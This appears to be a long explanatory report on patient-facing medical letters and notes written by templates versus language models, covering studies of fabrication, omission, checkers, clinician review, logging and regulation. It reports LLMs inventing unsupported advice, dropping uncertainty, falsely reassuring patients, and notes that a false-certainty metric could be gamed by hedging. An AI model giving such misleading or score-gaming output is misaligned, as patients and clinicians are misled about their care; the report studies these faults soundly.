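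> Your blood sugar has gone up a little since May, so try to cut down on sweet food. Your kidneys are not filtering quite as well as before, but this is common at your age and nothing to worry about. Keep taking your metformin as usual.

| Letter | Wording | What the patient loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Template | "Some of your results need attention" | Which result matters most, and why |
| Template | "Please contact the clinic" | How soon to call, and that the call is about metformin |
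| LLM | "a little", "not quite as well" | The size of the changes |
| LLM | "common at your age and nothing to worry about" | A reason to call the clinic |
| LLM | "Keep taking your metformin as usual" | The fact that the dose needs a review |
| LLM | Nothing about potassium | The fact that a test is missing |

The template's last two sentences have to suit everyone with an abnormal result, from a patient whose HbA1c is slightly high to one who needs a doctor that day. They alarm the patient with the slightly high result, yet may not prompt the one who needs a doctor to act quickly. A developer can improve them by adding a branch for each reason to call, but then has more rules to test.

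The LLM's letter is warmer and easier to read, but it is the more dangerous of the two. Nothing in the record supports its advice about sweet food or its reassurance about age. A patient who believes the letter has no reason to contact anyone about the metformin. A better prompt would prevent some of these faults, but they are realistic. *AI tools to simplify medical reports for patients* (2026) describes a study in Madrid that found oversimplification, fabrication and incoherence in medical reports simplified by language models.

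### Five kinds of drift

Researchers say a summary shows *semantic drift* when it gradually loses the exact meaning of its source. In October 2026, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber measured this in *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, using a task close to the diabetes letter. They generated 500 artificial one-day records of menstrual health from published data about real cycles, with fields such as cycle day, sleep, resting heart rate and symptoms. They left some fields empty, as they would be for someone with a cheap tracker. Three models then wrote summaries for the user: GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and the much smaller Phi-4-mini.

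| Kind of drift | Example from the study | Example in the diabetes letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claim | Reporting a raised heart-rate variability when the record has only temperature | "Your cholesterol is fine" |
| False certainty | "Your cycle is irregular" instead of "may be irregular" | "Your metformin dose is too high" instead of "may be too high" |
| Unsupported diagnosis | Suggesting endometriosis because of mild cramps | "You have chronic kidney disease" |
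| Omission | Leaving out that the cycle phase is uncertain | Leaving out the missing potassium test |
| Wrong urgency | "This is completely normal" about an ambiguous drop | "Nothing to worry about" |

Each model summarised each record with three different prompts, which made 4,500 summaries. The first prompt only asked for a summary. The second added *grounding instructions*, which told the model to stay within the record, preserve the record's uncertainty and not diagnose. The third kept those instructions and added everyday definitions of medical terms, which software retrieved from a collection of more than 50,000. The table gives averages for the three models.

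| Measure | Simple prompt | With grounding instructions | With instructions and definitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported claims | 24.2% | 18.8% | 17.8% |
| Uncertain findings stated as certain | 29.7% | 26.3% | 24.8% |
| Important fields omitted | 22.0% | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Summaries with an unsupported diagnosis | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |
| Tone, from 0 (reassuring) to 1 (alarming) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
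| Reading grade | 8.6 | 10.6 | 11.0 |

The grounding instructions reduced unsupported claims by about a fifth and raised the reading level by two school grades. The definitions raised the reading level much less but made the summaries longer. For one record, GPT-4o wrote 92 words with the simple prompt, 124 with the instructions, and 191 with both the instructions and the definitions.

The summaries of that record show the trade-off better than the averages do. The user had noted "Feeling a bit off today". GPT-4o's summary from the simple prompt described her sleep as "great", suggested less screen time and ended with "Keep up the good work caring for yourself!" Its summary from the prompt with instructions and definitions explained the follicular phase, then reported a confidence score of 0.86 for the data, which "suggests" a fairly reliable picture. The second summary stays closer to the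 record, but few users would know what to do with a confidence score.

Automatic tools did all the scoring, and nobody checked their scores against an expert's judgment. The test for false certainty is especially crude. If any field in a record was empty, the test counted statements about trends, for example, as overconfident unless they contained a word such as "may" or "likely", even when the record gave the trend plainly. A model could therefore improve its score by hedging facts that are certain. The test for omissions could count well-paraphrased information as missing, which may be why Phi-4-mini seemed to omit more when it had more guidance. The fall in unsupported claims from 18.8% to 17.8% is also partly due to a change of standard, because the tool accepted the retrieved definitions as support only for the summaries that used them.

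All three models are much less capable than those available in December 2026, so the percentages are probably too high for a current model. Precision and simplicity will probably still conflict, because qualifiers and explanations add words whichever model writes them. It is less clear whether patients would find the longer summaries harder, since Ayadi and colleagues measured reading grades and did not ask any readers.

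### Changing one word in a radiology report

If a radiologist writes "severe" instead of "mild", the patient's summary should change too. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*, tested this with six models in November 2026. They altered the "impression", the short conclusion of a radiology report, in two ways. First, they used software to replace terms with others that changed the meaning, drawing on a list of 247 terms that a radiologist had checked. The lightest version replaced one term and the heaviest replaced up to 16. Second, they used software to delete up to three of the most important points.

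In the example, the original impression reports mild thickening of the gallbladder wall with "no evidence" of inflammation. The altered one reports severe thickening and "cannot exclude" inflammation. A good summary of the altered version tells the patient that the thickening is severe and that the doctors can't rule out inflammation.

The researchers altered 13,801 CT and MRI reports in this way. They then had the models summarise the original and altered versions of 300 of them, using both a detailed prompt and a one-sentence prompt. GPT-5 judged 18,000 pairs of summaries. Any finding, description or recommendation that was not in the impression counted as a fabrication.

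When the software had replaced terms in a report, 28% to 30% of GPT-5-mini's summaries contained a fabrication, depending on the prompt. The rate was 35% to 36% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 42% for MedGemma (a medical model with 27 billion parameters), and over 60% for the two smallest models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. Some of these altered reports made little medical sense, which may have led the models to invent explanations. Reports with deleted points were still coherent, so GPT-5-mini's rate of 14% to 18% on those is a better guide to ordinary use.

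Even that figure may be too low by a radiologist's standard. Two trainee radiologists and GPT-5 judged 105 of GPT-5-mini's summaries, and at least two of the three judges found a fabrication in 66 of them (63%). However, the radiologists often disagreed with each other, especially about what counted as a fabrication.

The kind of fabrication matters more to a patient than the total. Of the 100 fabrications in those 66 summaries, 45 were follow-up recommendations that the radiologist had not made, 15 were added explanations, and only two were invented diseases. The published categories do not separate recommendations that could send a patient for a test nobody ordered, such as "you should have another scan in six months", from harmless ones that could also count as unsupported, such as "talk to your doctor about these results".

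The models were also prone to losing the words that tell a patient how bad a finding is, where it is and how sure the radiologist is. These are the shares of replaced terms that did not show up in the summaries:

| Type of term | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part of the body | 23.7% | 26.6% |
| Certainty, such as "cannot exclude" | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Description, such as "substantial" | 21.2% | 23.6% |
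| Disease | 8.1% | 11.7% |

The failure rate was much higher for some single words. GPT-5-mini failed to reflect a change to "suspicious" in 24 of 46 cases, and a change to the location term "low" in 19 of 44. In a radiology report, "suspicious" often means that the radiologist thinks a finding could be cancer, so a summary that drops the word can turn a warning into a neutral description.

These figures may overstate the loss. Software searched the judge's list of changes for the original terms, so it could have missed a change the judge described in everyday words. Leaving out "adjacent" may also be reasonable in a plain-language summary. But a clinic can use the method on its own system without settling these questions. For the diabetes letter, a tester would change the new eGFR from 52 to 28 and check whether the patient's letter becomes more urgent.

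### One fabrication in 60 heart reports

Results from ordinary, unaltered reports look better. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) describes patient-facing reports of heart ultrasound scans at a hospital in Xiamen, China. DeepSeek-V3.2 received each patient's history, diagnosis, previous scan and current findings, and wrote an explanation under four fixed headings. Two clinicians reviewed 60 of these reports and found one fabrication. The model had wrongly inferred from an isolated fault in the heart's electrical conduction that the patient needed a pacemaker.

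One error in 60 is 1.7%, but so small a sample can't rule out a much higher rate. The upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is the error rate *p* at which a sample of 60 would contain no more than one error only 2.5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ + 60*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.089.

The true rate could therefore be about 9%. At a hospital that sends 1,000 such reports a month, roughly 90 patients would then receive a report containing a fabrication, instead of 17. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the clinicians would have had to check about 555 reports and find no more than one error.

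The clinicians gave the reports 4.8 out of 5 for accuracy but 3.9 for how reasonable their recommendations were, the lowest of the four scores. This low score and the invented follow-up advice in the radiology test suggest that advice needs the closest review. In a clinic's own letters, the simplest precaution is to let the model explain results and have a doctor supply every instruction.

Sun and colleagues also measured anxiety in 100 patients, on a scale from 6 to 24. The average was 8.4 after the scan, 20.1 after patients received the technical report and 12.8 after they read a plain version reviewed by a clinician. Everyone read the technical report first, so some of the fall might have happened without the plain one, and the researchers treat the fall as an upper limit on the benefit. Alarifi and colleagues randomly assigned people to read either an original brain MRI report or ChatGPT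 5.2's simplified version, and found almost identical anxiety in the two groups. The participants were reading about a stranger's brain, so the study is a weak test of how either report would affect a patient's fear.

Lower anxiety is also a doubtful goal by itself. In the same experiment, people who understood the report better were slightly more anxious. The LLM's letter to the invented patient would probably produce very low anxiety scores, because it removes a worry the patient ought to have.

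### What patients understood

Many studies of patient-facing reports measure only readers' opinions. In *Large language model–based simplification of breast imaging reports*, for example, patients preferred ChatGPT-4's version to a radiologist's in 63% of comparisons. A few recent studies give readers a test instead.

In *A Cross-Sectional Study of GPT-4–Based Plain Language Translation of Clinical Notes* (2025), Kumar, Wang and colleagues gave each participant two original discharge notes and two that GPT-4 had rewritten in plain language. In *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter* (2026), Bert, Rosset and colleagues used invented letters and GPT-4 in two Italian studies, one with the public and one with medical and nursing students. Alarifi and colleagues included a quiz in their MRI experiment. Unlike the others, *No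 overall differences in breast cancer patients’ perception and comprehension* (2026) used a comparison text that was already in plain language. Patients read either ChatGPT-4o's summaries of medical evidence or the original plain-language summaries from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research.

| Study | Readers | Original text | LLM's text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kumar and colleagues | 553 adults | Baseline | 1.2 points higher on four questions |
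| Bert and colleagues, public | 341 adults | Median 2 out of 5 | Median 4 out of 5 |
| Bert and colleagues, students | 791 students | Median 3 out of 6 | Median 4 out of 6 |
| Alarifi and colleagues | 803 adults | Mean 5.61 out of 7 | Mean 5.78 out of 7 |
| *No overall differences…* | 133 patients with breast cancer | No significant overall difference | No significant overall difference |

LLMs helped most when they rewrote text that doctors had written for other doctors. They didn't improve comprehension overall when the original was already in plain language. A carefully written template is closer to a Cochrane summary than to a discharge note. The gain that Kumar and colleagues measured is evidence for plain language, and a clinic may be able to get much of it from a template of approved sentences, without an LLM.

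Another explanation for the small gain in the MRI experiment is that participants had little room to improve. Over 80% had a degree, and those who read the original report already answered 80% of the questions correctly. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, the benefit was larger for people who reported less health knowledge, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Large language models (LLMs) substantially improved patient comprehension of discharge summaries*. But that study lost many of the readers who most needed the help, because only 553 of the 1,039 people who enrolled finished, and those who dropped out were disproportionately Black and less educated.

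The Italian letters show the weakness of readability formulas. GPT-4's letter for the public had almost the same score as the original on the Gulpease index, an Italian readability measure (48.6 and 49.9). Readers still scored twice as high with GPT-4's letter, presumably because GPT-4 had also reorganised the text and explained things. The new letter did not help them find the date of the follow-up appointment, which is among the most useful facts in a discharge letter. A template can print that date on its own line. Bert and colleagues assigned the letters by whether a reader's age was odd or even, which is weaker than random assignment but unlikely to explain such a large difference in readers' scores.

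None of these four papers gave patients a report about their own health. *A Prospective Controlled Trial of Large Language Model-based Simplification* (2025) did, giving 200 people with cancer either their standard CT report or a version that Llama 3.3 70B had simplified and a radiologist had reviewed. Patients who received the simplified version read it in a median of two minutes, compared with seven for the standard report, and rated their understanding much higher. Yet radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and omissions in 7%, and they judged that 4% had severe factual errors and 4% had severe omissions.

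Little is known about whether patients then do anything differently. *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication* (Hasani, Richter and colleagues, 2025) describes two planned randomised trials in which neurosurgery patients receive plain versions of their documents before a consultation, but the main outcome is the quality of the conversation. *Artificial intelligence-generated pre-visit summaries improved communication outcomes in neurosurgical consultations* (Cheng, 2026) reports that patients who received such summaries described better interactions. A study of whether patients take the right dose or attend the right appointment would be more useful.

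### Letters that tried to change behaviour

The best evidence on what patients do after reading a computer-written letter is 25 years old and comes from a rule-based system that Reiter helped develop. In *Cost effectiveness of computer tailored and non-tailored smoking cessation letters*, Lennox, Osman and colleagues (2001) sent letters to smokers in Aberdeen. Each smoker filled in a questionnaire, and the rules put them into one of seven categories based on whether they intended to stop and how they weighed the pros and cons. The category determined the letter's main topics, and further rules chose text about the smoker's own reasons for stopping and expected difficulties. For example, a heavy smoker with no wish to stop received a short letter that acknowledged this and recommended nicotine replacement for any later attempt.

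The researchers randomly assigned 2,553 smokers to receive a tailored letter, a standard letter or only a note of thanks. They made the standard letter by running a blank questionnaire through the same software, so both letters drew on the same expert text. After six months, they tested the saliva of people who said they had stopped smoking.

| Letter | Confirmed as having stopped |
| --- | --- |
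| Tailored | 3.5% (30 of 857) |
| Standard | 4.4% (37 of 846) |
| Thanks only | 2.6% (22 of 850) |

The difference between the tailored and standard letters could easily be due to chance. The trial was also weaker than planned, because the researchers had expected 8% of the control group to stop. Still, the result does not suggest that tailoring helped, and the developers titled a later paper about the system *Lessons from a failure*. More people remembered the tailored letter (64% against 46%) and kept it (29% against 19%), so tailoring would have looked successful if the researchers had measured only those outcomes.

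Other trials are more favourable to tailoring. *Study protocol for iQuit in Practice* cites a Cochrane review of 25 trials with 28,189 participants, in which people who received tailored materials were 31% more likely to stop smoking. The evidence was strongest when the comparison group received nothing. In Aberdeen, the tailored letter also did about 35% better than no letter, close to the average in the review, but the standard letter did surprisingly well.

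These trials are only partly relevant to result letters. The advice to stop smoking is the same for everyone, so a standard letter can contain everything that matters, whereas a letter to the invented patient is useless without their own results. Still, the finding is a reason to doubt that an LLM's more personal style will be enough to make patients act.

Trials of ordinary template result letters seem to be rare, but software can help a clinic word these letters. In a randomised trial of 211 people who write health information, those who used an automated editing tool produced text that required fewer years of schooling to understand, according to Sydney Health Literacy Lab's *Trial Evaluation*. A clinic could run each template sentence through such a tool once, before its doctors approve the wording. It could then show the finished letter to a few patients with diabetes and ask what they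 would do next. If the letter is clear, they should say they would contact the clinic about their metformin dose.

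## Tracing, reviewing and answering for a report

Suppose the clinic's letter about the invented patient includes "No known allergies", which the record doesn't support because its allergy field is empty. The family doctor relies on the letter and prescribes penicillin, and the patient has an allergic reaction. The clinic now has to find out where the sentence came from, why nobody removed it and who is responsible.

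### Investigating one false sentence

If an automatic template wrote the letter, the investigator can search the rules for the sentence. Only rule 5 contains it, and the current rule, from version 13, prints it only when someone has entered "none known". But according to the log, the letter was produced with version 12. In that version, rule 5 had only two branches. It listed the allergies if the field had any content and otherwise printed "No known allergies". The field was empty in the saved data, so the missing branch caused the error.

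If the saved field had contained "none known", the rule would have worked correctly, and the investigator would need to find out who made the entry. Without the saved data, the investigator might be unable to tell whether the rule or the entry was wrong.

The first steps are similar with an LLM. The saved input shows whether the program sent "Allergies: not recorded", sent nothing about allergies or sent another patient's data. The prompt may contain an obvious likely cause, such as an example letter that includes "No known allergies". But if the input and prompt both look sound, the investigator has no rule to read, because the sentence came from billions of small calculations and nobody can identify the one that went wrong.

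The investigator can still experiment. Suppose the same model, with the same input and settings, writes the letter 200 times and includes the false sentence in six of them (3%). The investigator then removes the example letter from the prompt, and the sentence appears in none of the next 200. If the true rate were still 3%, the probability of this would be

0.97²⁰⁰ = 0.002,

so the example letter probably contributed to the error. With only 50 letters the probability would be 22%, and the result would mean little. The experiment identifies something the clinic can change, but it can't prove that the sentence will never come back. It also depends on the vendor still offering the same version of the model.

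### What to log

| What to keep | Automatic template | LLM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input | The value of each field when the software wrote the letter | The exact text that the model received, and the fields it came from |
| Instructions | The version of the rules and thresholds | The version of the prompt, note format and example letters |
| Software | The version of the program | The exact model version, the service that ran it and the settings |
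| Reason for each sentence | The rule that printed it | No equivalent, though some products link sentences to their sources |
| Output | The letter as sent | The model's original text and the letter as sent |
| Review | Who approved the rule's wording, and when | Who reviewed this letter, when, and what they changed |

With an AI scribe, the clinic also needs the transcript and, because the transcript may be wrong, the recording. But recordings of consultations are sensitive, so the clinic has to weigh patients' privacy against its ability to investigate a complaint months later.

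A buyer may not be able to get everything in the table. None of the three commercial scribes that Fox and colleagues tested came with a version identifier, so they could identify the notes only by date. They collected 121 notes in June 2026 and the other 444 in August. If a vendor updated its product between those dates, nobody outside the company can tell which errors came from which version.

Fox and colleagues kept much better records of the models they controlled. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, their companion paper on automated checkers, the software ran a model only if its exact name was in a central file, and each run produced a log with digital fingerprints of the prompts and data. They also set a seed, a number meant to fix the main checker's random choices, but the same prompt still gave different text on repeat calls. They therefore released the original outputs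 and advised anyone repeating the work to expect the same rates but not the same wording. A clinic should also save its letters, because it may not be able to generate the same text again.

### Source links and the model's own explanation

Some products link each statement in a report to the passage it came from. If the false allergy sentence linked to an empty field, the reader would see that nothing supports it. A link to "eGFR 52" would let the family doctor check the number in seconds.

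The reader still has to judge whether the linked passage supports the statement. In Fox and colleagues' test, for example, the doctor mentioned a thumb splint and retracted it in the next sentence, but two of the scribes recorded it as applied. A link from that entry to the doctor's first sentence would seem to confirm it.

The source may also be wrong, especially if an LLM wrote it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) added artificial AI-written content to old hospital records and had LLMs summarise them. Some of the added content suggested diagnoses that the record did not support. A clinician who reviewed 24 pairs of summaries found ten cases in which such a diagnosis had carried over, always as a "possible" one. In a real hospital, a link from the summary would lead to the earlier AI note, which would contain the diagnosis. To find the original mistake, the investigator would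 need to know which notes an LLM had drafted and then trace their content back to a recording or a test.

Links also cannot show what a report leaves out, because an omitted fact has no sentence to link from. A product could highlight the parts of the source that no sentence links to. But in a consultation transcript, most of the highlighted text would be greetings, repetition and small talk, and the doctor would have to search through it to find an omitted fact, such as an allergy.

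The clinic could also ask the LLM why it wrote "No known allergies". The reply might be that the record listed no allergies. But the model produces this reply the same way it produced the letter, by predicting likely words, so the reply may not match the calculations that produced the sentence. The real influence might have been the example letter or how often the phrase occurs in medical notes. An explanation can suggest what to test, but the investigator still has to change the prompt or input and see whether the error rate changes.

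### Automated fact checkers

A second model can check a report before anyone reads it. The checker in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) breaks a summary into small claims, each with a subject, an attribute, a value and a time. It compares each claim with the patient's electronic record and marks it "Supported" or "Not Supported". For the diabetes letter, "eGFR has fallen to 52 from 61 in May" would become two claims, one about the new result and one about May's. Because each claim includes a time, the checker can detect whether the two results are swapped. Two clinicians judged 97 of 104 summaries to be clinically consistent, but missing times were among the common errors.

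Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in hospital summaries. At that rate, the checker and clinicians would disagree on about two statements in a 30-statement summary.

A checker can reduce errors even if many of its alarms are false. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that checks answers against heart guidelines and corrects them. The first drafts contained 284 confirmed hallucinations, and after correction 32 answers (1.7% of the total) still contained a genuine error. But only 45% to 51% of the statements the checker rejected were hallucinations. Two checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. False alarms matter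 little when software does the rewriting, but a doctor who has to read every alarm may start to ignore them.

### Why checkers miss omissions

Omissions are much harder to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured this using notes built to contain all the important facts in a transcript, and copies of those notes with one error each. In the main test, 293 copies lacked a fact and 202 had a fact added or altered. GPT-5.4 checked the notes under eight designs, which varied what it looked for, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and how many times it ran.

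A checker ranks a pair correctly when it gives the flawed copy a lower score than the original, and guessing would achieve this in half of the pairs. The eight designs ranked 79% to 94% of pairs correctly when facts had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% when facts had been omitted. A clinic's task is even harder, because it has one note and no perfect copy to compare it with. One design flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

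The likely reason is that a model can check a false sentence against the transcript, but has no sentence to check when a fact is left out. The researchers therefore had models list the important facts in the transcript first and then look for each one in the note. One version used separate steps and flagged a note if a critical fact was missing. The other used a single prompt and gave the model more room to reason.

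| Method | Omissions caught in test notes | False alarms in test notes | Omissions caught in scribes' notes | False alarms in scribes' notes | Cost per note |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best ordinary checker | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% | $0.036 |
| Fact list, separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% | $0.45 |
| Fact list, single prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% | $0.046 |

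Listing the facts is clearly helpful, but both methods missed most omissions in the test notes. They caught more in the commercial scribes' notes but also raised far more false alarms. Some of those alarms may have pointed to real errors. The researchers counted a note as clean if their earlier review had confirmed no error in it, and they had used a strict standard for confirming errors.

The single prompt caught 32.2% of omissions after the researchers reset its threshold for the scribes' notes, and it wrongly flagged 5.2% of notes without an omission. Fox and colleagues had confirmed an omission in 15.4% of their notes. Among 1,000 similar notes, the checker would correctly flag about 50 of the 154 with an omission, miss the other 104 and wrongly flag 44. A clinic can use the checker to decide which notes need a closer look, but an unflagged note could still omit an allergy.

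The more expensive method names the missing fact. A doctor can quickly check whether a note records a clindamycin allergy, but with only a low score, they would have to reread everything. In about three-quarters of the scribes' notes that it correctly flagged, the method named a fact that seemed to match the confirmed omission. However, it was poor at recognising fabrications, so a clinic would also need to run an ordinary checker.

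Both methods almost always missed the error when a fact was missing from its proper place but appeared elsewhere in the note. The separate steps caught none of 57 such cases and the single prompt caught four. For example, a penicillin allergy might be absent from "Allergies" but appear in the reasoning behind a prescription, where a doctor could easily overlook it.

Buyers should also ask what a vendor has told its checker to look for. The researchers' own company had instructed a checker it had in use not to count omissions as errors. Deleting that instruction did not help, but explicitly telling the checker to report important omissions raised the share of flawed notes it flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%.

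### How much a clinician's signature guarantees

Vendors and health services often rely on a clinician to read each draft and correct it. The best test of this safeguard is to plant errors in drafts and count how many the clinicians find. Biro and colleagues did this in 2025 with AI-drafted messages to patients. According to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, the doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. They did not have the source document, which probably made the task harder.

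The same paper collects figures for easier tasks. In one study, clinicians who could consult the source found 50.4% of omissions. In another, twelve radiologists searched reports for missing words and found 62% on average, with individual scores from 42% to 92%. The chance of catching an error may therefore depend heavily on who signs the report.

Suppose a scribe writes 1,000 notes and 248 contain one important error each, matching the 24.8% rate that Fox and colleagues found after they excluded invented identities and dates. If doctors caught a third of the errors, 165 signed notes would still be wrong. Doctors may do better with their own patients, because they remember the visit. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten doctors commented on AI summaries during their normal work and reported missing information more often than hallucinations.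 They therefore noticed some omissions, but we can't tell from their comments how many they missed.

Part of the problem is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed were AI suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. It is worrying that experts could be misled so easily in their own field, although rating a scan is different from checking a letter, and a real product might be wrong less often.

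Reviewers also miss errors in text. They missed leftover template sentences in the Cincinnati radiology reports, and a Mayo Clinic pathologist rated flawed LLM drafts as perfect.

Edits are a poor measure of how well clinicians review drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real-world pilots almost always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them. This shows that they read the drafts, but they may have been editing for length, since the drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), an automated checker found an average of 0.69 errors per draft overall and 0.27 in the drafts that clinicians used. Clinicians evidently tended to avoid the worst drafts, but they still used some with flagged errors.

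Record systems keep logs that can show which drafts clinicians used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed such logs for 75 health professionals in New York, who used 19.4% of the drafts they received. A log could also show that the doctor opened the invented patient's letter and signed it eight seconds later. But even a long gap between opening and signing would not prove that the doctor compared the letter with the record.

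A clinic can measure how well its doctors catch errors by adding known errors to drafts about fictional patients. If few doctors notice a false "No known allergies", the clinic could require them to confirm allergies and medicines against the record on a separate screen before they sign. Nobody seems to have tested whether this catches more errors, and doctors might eventually click through that screen without checking the record.

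### Legal duties

Several governments were still changing their rules in 2026, so a clinic should check the current text before relying on the rules below. The table shows who has to act and whether the rules treat fixed text differently from an LLM.

| Rules | Who must do what | Fixed rules compared with LLMs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US device law | The maker must meet device rules unless an exemption applies | Same test, but a fixed rule is easier to explain |
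| US certification of record systems | The developer must give users information about decision-support tools | Longer list for models that learn from data |
| California's law on patient messages | The clinic must label clinical messages written by generative AI, unless a licensed professional has reviewed them | Fixed text is outside the law |
| EU AI Act | Makers and users of high-risk systems must keep logs and provide human oversight | Rules written entirely by people are generally outside the law |
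| Device law in Great Britain | The maker must meet device rules if the product has a medical purpose | Same test |
| NHS England's expectations for scribes | Users must review the output, and hospital boards must manage the risks | Apply to scribes, so not to a template that writes from the record |

A 2016 US law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals if, among other conditions, they can review the basis of each recommendation for themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. In the diabetes letter, "Please review the metformin dose" is a recommendation. A template can print the rule behind it, which is that eGFR has fallen by at least 5. An LLM can cite the two eGFR results, but it has no such rule to print. The exemption does not cover recommendations to patients, so the same sentence could have a different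 legal status in the patient's letter.

Since January 2025, US certification rules have required developers of certified record systems to disclose more about tools that learned from data than about tools that follow written guidelines. In December 2025, the US health department proposed dropping much of this requirement.

California's law also took effect in January 2025. If an LLM writes to a patient about their clinical information and no licensed professional reviews the message, the clinic must state that AI generated it and explain how to reach a person. A template letter with the same words doesn't need this notice. Because reviewed messages are exempt, the review log is important legal evidence. However, Biro and colleagues' results suggest that a reviewed message can easily still contain an error.

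The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer how to produce its output, and this definition generally excludes the diabetes template. The Act covers LLMs, but a report generator counts as high-risk mainly if it is part of a medical device that needs outside certification. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. The Act's requirement for visible labels on AI-written text applies to text published to inform the public, not to private letters.

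Under British law, whether a product is a medical device depends on what its maker intends it to do. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) explained how this applies to AI scribes in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, published on July 29, 2026. A scribe that summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device, and neither is one that drafts a discharge letter from the patient's record. A scribe becomes a device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's approval. Even without those functions, a scribe is a device if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and a disclaimer elsewhere does not cancel that claim.

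By the same reasoning, the simple template could face stricter regulation than an LLM. An LLM that only restates the invented patient's results would probably not be a device. The template's dose check uses those results to recommend a change in care, which may give it a medical purpose. The line "No potassium result" is less of a concern because, in the MHRA's examples, software may point out missing data.

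The guidance relaxed the earlier British position. In April 2025, NHS England's guidance treated scribes as medical devices if they produced summaries for a medical purpose, according to Sinclair McAusland's *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*. The Royal College of Physicians objected to the change because it leaves more responsibility with individual clinicians and hospitals. The college also warned that regulators could treat similar products differently because of how companies market them.

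The rules may change again. A British commission published its recommendations on September 10 in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), and the government accepted all 44, according to Robinson (2026) in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*. In October, American and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, RAPS reported in *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*.

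For now, NHS England expects the people who use scribes to review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for patient care. *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), its joint letter with the MHRA, also tells hospital boards to train staff, consider automation bias and set clear lines of accountability. The letter does not settle who would pay compensation if a signed note harmed a patient, but it tells hospitals to secure contract rights to audit a product and manage changes to it, including the vendor's model updates. A hospital could use those rights to demand version numbers and advance notice of updates, so that an investigator can identify which model wrote an entry such as "No known allergies".

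## Combining fixed rules with a language model

A hybrid system uses explicit rules for part of the work and an LLM for the rest. If a rule had printed the false "No known allergies", the clinic could have traced it to one line of code, even if an LLM had written the rest of the letter. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to combine rules with an LLM. In all of them, the software treats the model's text as data and uses a rule to decide whether to accept it.

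Four designs for combining rules with an LLM cover most clinical reports. Rules can choose the facts for an LLM to put into words, or an LLM can extract facts for a template to print. An LLM can also draft templates for experts to approve, and rules can check an LLM's draft. Each design prevents some errors but allows new ones where output passes between the rules and the model.

### Rules choose the facts and an LLM writes

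For the invented patient, code would send the LLM a short list of findings, such as the fall in eGFR and the need for a dose review, and the LLM would turn the list into a letter. *Think Fast, Talk Smart* used this approach for sleep messages and showed that it prevents most mistakes in arithmetic and selection.

The remaining errors are in the wording. The LLM might write, "Kidney function has dipped slightly on metformin, with an eGFR of 52, so you may wish to consider the dose." The number is right, but "slightly" plays down the fall, "on metformin" hints that the drug caused it, and "may wish to consider" makes a request sound optional.

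*Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by limiting how strongly the report may state each finding. The software builds a list of claims from statistical results and records each claim's source, numbers, direction and strongest allowed wording. Code prints the numbers, and the LLM writes only short linking passages. In one brain-scan study, 10,041 connections differed between obese and normal-weight people, but only eight did after adjustment for body mass index. The first number would mislead without the second, so the software keeps both in one claim and forbids phrases such as "independent obesity effect". In the diabetes letter, a single claim could likewise link the fall in eGFR to the dose review.

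Fan and colleagues compared this system with a template whose values an LLM selected. With that template, only 61.1% of the numbers overlapped between runs on the same data. When the claims were fixed first, the overlap rose by 37.4 percentage points for brain-scan reports and 20.5 for reports of clinical trials. These were research reports, written in 2026 by models from two providers, including DeepSeek. The result is still relevant to clinics because it means that fixed sentences do not make a report consistent if an LLM chooses what goes into them.

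### LCDS and discharge summaries

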